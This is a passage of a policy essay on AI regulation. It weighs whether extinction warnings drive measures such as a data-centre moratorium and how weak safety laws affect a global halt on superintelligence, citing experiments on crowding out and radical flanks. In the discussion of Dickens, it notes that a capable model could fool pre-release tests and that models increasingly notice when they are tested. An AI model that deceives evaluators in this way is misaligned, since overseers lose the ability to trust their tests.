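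The moratorium bill is the better evidence that warnings about catastrophe feed these restrictions. At its launch, Bernie Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. His Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) cites remarks by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei about slowing AI down in support of the bill. Hassabis and Amodei had said they would back a slowdown if other countries joined in, a condition the bill does not include. The warnings Sanders used came from the heads of AI companies, who would have given them whether or not safety groups campaigned.

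Ocasio-Cortez used the same vocabulary for different harms. She listed government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills, then spoke of "the existential harm AI poses to our society". In 2023, Blumenthal had similarly taken Altman's sentence about humanity's existence to be about jobs. People now use safety advocates' words for human extinction to call AI harmful in general, which makes it easier for warnings of catastrophe to strengthen the case for unrelated measures.

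Still, Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, says the bill is meant to protect workers, consumers and the environment. Both sponsors would probably have attacked the AI industry on those grounds even without warnings about catastrophe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says the bill tries to link data centres, the most visible sign of AI in many towns, to the technology itself. If that is right, the warnings may have gained more from local anger about data centres than they contributed to the bill.

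New York's chatbot law is a less clear case. The Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that Hochul signed it "amid growing warnings about the existential risks" of AI and during her re-election campaign. The warnings may have made her more eager to sign, or she may simply have wanted to be seen protecting children.

Two things that rise together may also have a common cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the claim that talk of extinction increased investment in AI, and offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased both. Warnings and restrictions could likewise rise together because models, as they become more capable, alarm researchers, worry parents and need more electricity.

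### How much the feeding could matter

Warnings about catastrophe can do little to improve the chances of a bill that passes a committee 22 to 0, or of a local limit that wins in 40 places out of 41. They could matter more for a national moratorium, which starts with a low probability of passing and whose sponsors rely on them. Lansing expects the next Congress to debate one.

Suppose a public campaign about catastrophe makes a federal targeted law 10 percentage points more likely and the moratorium 2 points more likely. If the targeted law is worth +6, as before, making it more likely adds 0.6 to the campaign's expected value. The added chance of a moratorium would cancel that gain only if the moratorium were worth −30, five times as bad as the targeted law is good. Someone who thinks that AI will soon cure major diseases and that China would not slow down might well put the harm that high,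 and should then want much better evidence than anyone has collected on whether warnings lead to such restrictions. Others fear extinction and would count a national halt as a benefit, so for them the 2 points are a further reason to campaign.

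## A halt to advanced AI: do weak laws help or hinder it?

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think that even a national halt would not be enough, because companies in other countries would keep developing advanced AI. They want an international agreement that stops everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at almost every cognitive task. By that standard, a law that makes companies publish safety plans achieves very little. It may still be better than no law, and it may make the agreement more or less likely.

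### What the campaigners want

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked for only a six-month pause, and Silicon Valley ignored it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). On 22 October 2025 the institute published a more demanding statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

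The signatories did not all describe the request the same way. One stressed in Asia Times that it was a call for a global ban and not a temporary pause. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was only a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Hardin also reports that in the institute's own poll of Americans, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation and 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. At least 37 per cent must have held both views, so many Americans don't see regulation and a halt as competing options.

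*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2026), explains how a halt might work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training any new model with more than 10^24 computing operations. Training with more than 10^22 would require approval and monitoring. Inspectors would monitor the chips that train AI, and nobody could keep more than about $500,000 worth of them outside monitored sites. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, since models could otherwise improve without more computing power. The ban might last for decades, but people could keep using existing AI.

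The ban would start at one-hundredth of the computing power threshold in California's SB 53, so it would forbid many new models that the state laws do not cover. Scher and colleagues insist on a global agreement because they estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. They acknowledge that their plan would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist, and they propose building up to the plan in stages.

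The campaign for a halt grew in 2026. In May, MIRI published a draft agreement inspired by the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. On 14 November, protesters in about 20 cities asked Trump and President Xi Jinping of China to negotiate a ban on superintelligence, though only about 150 came to the San Francisco rally, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. A week later, roughly 1,000 people marched in London with the British branch of PauseAI (ETV Bharat, *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London*, 2026), about three times as many as in February.

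Governments have offered much less than a halt. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders did agree that people should take part in any major military decision that uses AI. A treaty was therefore not the realistic alternative to any weak law that legislators considered in 2026. People who want a treaty have to ask how a weak law would affect the chances of getting one later.

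### What weak laws could do

Michael Dickens, a writer who wants a global ban, thinks weak laws can do little directly to stop a superintelligent AI from pursuing its own aims (*How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, 2026). Tests before release might catch a dangerous model, but one clever enough to kill everyone could also fool the tests. A law that shut down any model that failed the tests would no longer be weak.

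He puts more hope in indirect effects. A halt would need officials who know which companies can build advanced AI, and they could start collecting that information under a weak law. He also thinks an AI might do something frightening before it could do something fatal, and that governments might then act if they hear about it.

| Type of law | How Dickens thinks it could help | His doubts |
|---|---|---|
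| Export controls on AI chips | Slow AI abroad; leave fewer rivals to bring into a pause | Do nothing about competition among American companies |
| A government body for safety standards | Spreads good practice; settles who would oversee later rules | None given |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Show officials and the public the danger; could trigger shutdowns under a later law | Models increasingly notice that they are in a test |
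| Published safety plans | Make companies have a plan that outsiders can criticise | Most already publish one; a duty to follow it may encourage empty plans |
| Notice of large training runs | Any later limit on training would need it | He can't see what it achieves alone |
| Whistleblower protection | Brings dangerous conduct to light | Small effect |
| Incident reports | Same | Incidents may not happen, or may come too late |
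| Protection of models against theft | Stops rivals from catching up by copying | Would have to be very strict to work |

But he also sees several drawbacks to weak laws. They take up time that advocates could spend on strong ones. They may also crowd out strong laws, an effect he calls regulation fatigue. They slow useful technology a little, and a group that wants a global halt may confuse people by asking for safety plans. He gives little weight to the companies' complaint that laws get in the way of their own, more sensible precautions, because he doesn't trust them to take any.

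Dickens concludes that weak laws are good and is happy when people campaign for them, but he would rather put extra effort into strong ones. He admits his arguments are far from definitive. He also thinks that what someone working in policy should do probably depends more on their position than on which law is better in the abstract.

### A good law and a good use of an hour

Dickens can praise a law and decline to work on it because whether a law is good and whether it deserves the next hour of someone's time are separate questions. Suppose an advocate values a global halt at 1,000 and a weak law at 5. With invented probabilities, the advocate has three ways to spend time:

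- A thousand hours of campaigning for the weak law makes it 10 percentage points more likely, which is worth 0.5, or 0.0005 an hour.
- A thousand hours of campaigning for the halt makes it a tenth of a point more likely, which is worth 1, or 0.001 an hour.
- A public statement of support for the weak law takes two hours and makes it a tenth of a point more likely, which is worth 0.005, or 0.0025 an hour.

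This advocate should write the statement and then return to campaigning for the halt. Dickens recommends roughly this, noting that endorsing a bill requires very little of an organisation. The result depends on the figure of a tenth of a point for the halt, which nobody knows how to estimate. If the true figure is below a twentieth of a point, campaigning for the weak law is better.

With the same values, even a small effect on the chance of a halt can outweigh the weak law's direct benefit. The law would do harm overall if it made a halt more than half a percentage point less likely, and its value would double if it made a halt half a point more likely. No study could measure such a small change in the chance of a treaty. Evidence can only suggest whether a weak law tends to help or hinder a stronger one.

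Dickens found the evidence on this inconclusive. The best he knew of was a 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues of research on the foot-in-the-door effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and some suggested the opposite. The referendum study by zdgroff was also inconclusive on this point.

### Experiments on crowding out

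David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested the opposite idea, crowding out, in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). They asked people to imagine being policymakers and decide whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 per ton. Some participants could also choose a much milder measure, which would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. These participants could pick both. In the later experiments, the researchers instead changed which measure people considered first.

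| Experiment | People | Support for the tax alone or first | Support with the mild measure available or first | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 201 | 70% | 55% | 0.025 |
| 1B, costs of the tax played down | 401 | 72% | 63% | 0.069 |
| 1B, costs spelled out | 399 | 46% | 38% | 0.114 |
| 2 | 402 | 45% | 26% | below 0.001 |
| 3A | 409 | 61% | 43% | below 0.001 |
| 3B, policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% | 0.001 |
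| 4 | 379 | 70% | 60% | 0.064 |

Support for the tax fell in all seven comparisons, by between 8 and 19 percentage points, although three of the differences could be due to chance. Support didn't fall when the mild measure concerned pensions, so people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies. The effect also appeared among graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. Considering the tax first did not lower support for the mild measure, which stayed at about 86 per cent. If AI policy works the same way, asking for a halt should not reduce support for a weak law.

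Hagmann and colleagues think the mild measure gives people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. In their last experiment, telling people how little the mild measure would cut emissions brought support for the tax back up to 72 per cent, and 79 per cent still supported the mild measure. An AI campaigner who endorses a weak law could likewise say in the same statement that it won't prevent a catastrophe. This would also reduce the risk of confusing people, which worries Dickens.

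The experiments are limited evidence about legislation because the choices were hypothetical and people made them minutes after reading about the policies. A legislature may take up the strong proposal years after passing the weak one, when people may have forgotten the weak law or seen it fail. The carbon tax would also have raised participants' own bills, which gave them a reason to prefer something painless. A halt to AI would have less visible downsides, such as medicines that nobody discovers, and it is unclear whether voters would feel them as much.

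### Does a radical demand help a moderate one?

Campaigners sometimes hope for an effect in the other direction, which sociologists call the radical flank effect, in which a radical group makes a moderate one look reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested it in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a moderate group, whose description never changed. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and aims separately. In the climate experiment, the first group either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property, and it wanted either to end fossil fuel use within a year or to phase it out for cars and heating over 15 years.

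When the first group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 points. The gain was small, about a seventh of the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers varied). The first group's aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment.

The difference between tactics and aims matters for AI because the campaign for a halt has a radical aim but mostly peaceful tactics. An exception is Pull The Plug, a British group of about 300 members that interrupts industry events. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that other AI campaigns have rejected such direct action. So the experiments give little reason to think that calling for a halt makes targeted laws look either moderate or extreme.

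Other studies disagree about the effect of radical tactics.

- Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people in Britain about the protest group Just Stop Oil. Those who became more aware of it also came to support the moderate group Friends of the Earth more. But the researchers did not control who heard about the protests, so something else may explain the link.
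- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, found a similar contrast in experiments with 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. Its strength depended on how much people already sympathised with the cause.
- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a much larger experiment, with 8,001 people in France. It found no benefit to a moderate group. Reading about extreme protests also lowered support for climate policies, and the more extreme the protest, the greater the fall.
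- Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, of 178 and 511 people, that found no harm to the wider cause.

The French result deserves the most weight, because small studies can easily miss a modest loss of support. It gives AI campaigners a reason to avoid blocking roads or damaging data centres.

Simpson and colleagues warn that the contrast may disappear if opponents persuade the public that the radical and moderate groups are the same, as they often are in AI policy. The London marchers wanted tighter regulation as well as a pause, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. On 20 October activists in 50 American cities called for a freeze on AI development so that Congress could write rules. Some in San Francisco carried signs about data centres' use of water (KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’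 Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026)). An opponent could easily describe a bill on safety plans as these campaigners' first step towards a halt.

### What has happened to AI laws

Dickens argued that backing SB 53 or the RAISE Act could not crowd out a stronger bill, because no stronger bill was competing with either. That was true of SB 53 in California, but Governor Hochul then used SB 53's text to replace most of the RAISE Act, New York's stronger bill. This is the clearest case so far of a weak AI law weakening a stronger bill, although she might otherwise have vetoed the RAISE Act.

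Elsewhere, existing laws do not seem to have hindered legislators much when they wanted to go further. Illinois added yearly audits, and some of the latest bills in Congress come closer to a halt by requiring approval before release or letting officials limit how fast a model's abilities grow. The summer's incidents probably did more to produce those bills than the state laws did. A weak federal law that bars states from passing stricter ones is a greater danger. Even that matters less to someone who wants a treaty, since no state can sign one, though state laws do keep up the pressure on Congress.

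Dickens's idea that frightening events would build support for stronger measures has held up well. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the break-in at Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, Formosa Deportiva reports. But it isn't clear that weak laws helped. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems, and Coxon could have resigned and spoken out without any whistleblower law.

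There is little sign that calls for a halt have damaged targeted laws. The pause letter of 2023 came shortly before the EU added rules for the most capable models, and may have helped bring them about. The SAFE AI Act gained a Republican sponsor in November 2026, when campaigning for a halt peaked. If the campaigning had made targeted laws look extreme, Republicans would probably have kept away. But the same incidents alarmed both protesters and legislators, so the timing doesn't show that the protests helped. Trump has also said he wants AI companies to police themselves.

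### Export controls and the treaty

Of the weak policies, Dickens likes export controls on chips best, though they could also get in the way of a halt most directly. He calls them close to a free win because both safety advocates and people who want faster AI progress support them. He considers the objection that the controls push other countries to make their own chips, but finds it too clever to be convincing.

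Events in November 2026 give the objection some support. The Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi. After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy as it tried to build up its own industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind, so the controls may be gaining the time that Dickens wants. But Scher and colleagues would verify a halt by tracking chips from the few companies that make them, and warn that this gets harder as the supply chain becomes less concentrated. Bessent also said American companies must keep their lead over China, the country whose agreement a halt would need most.
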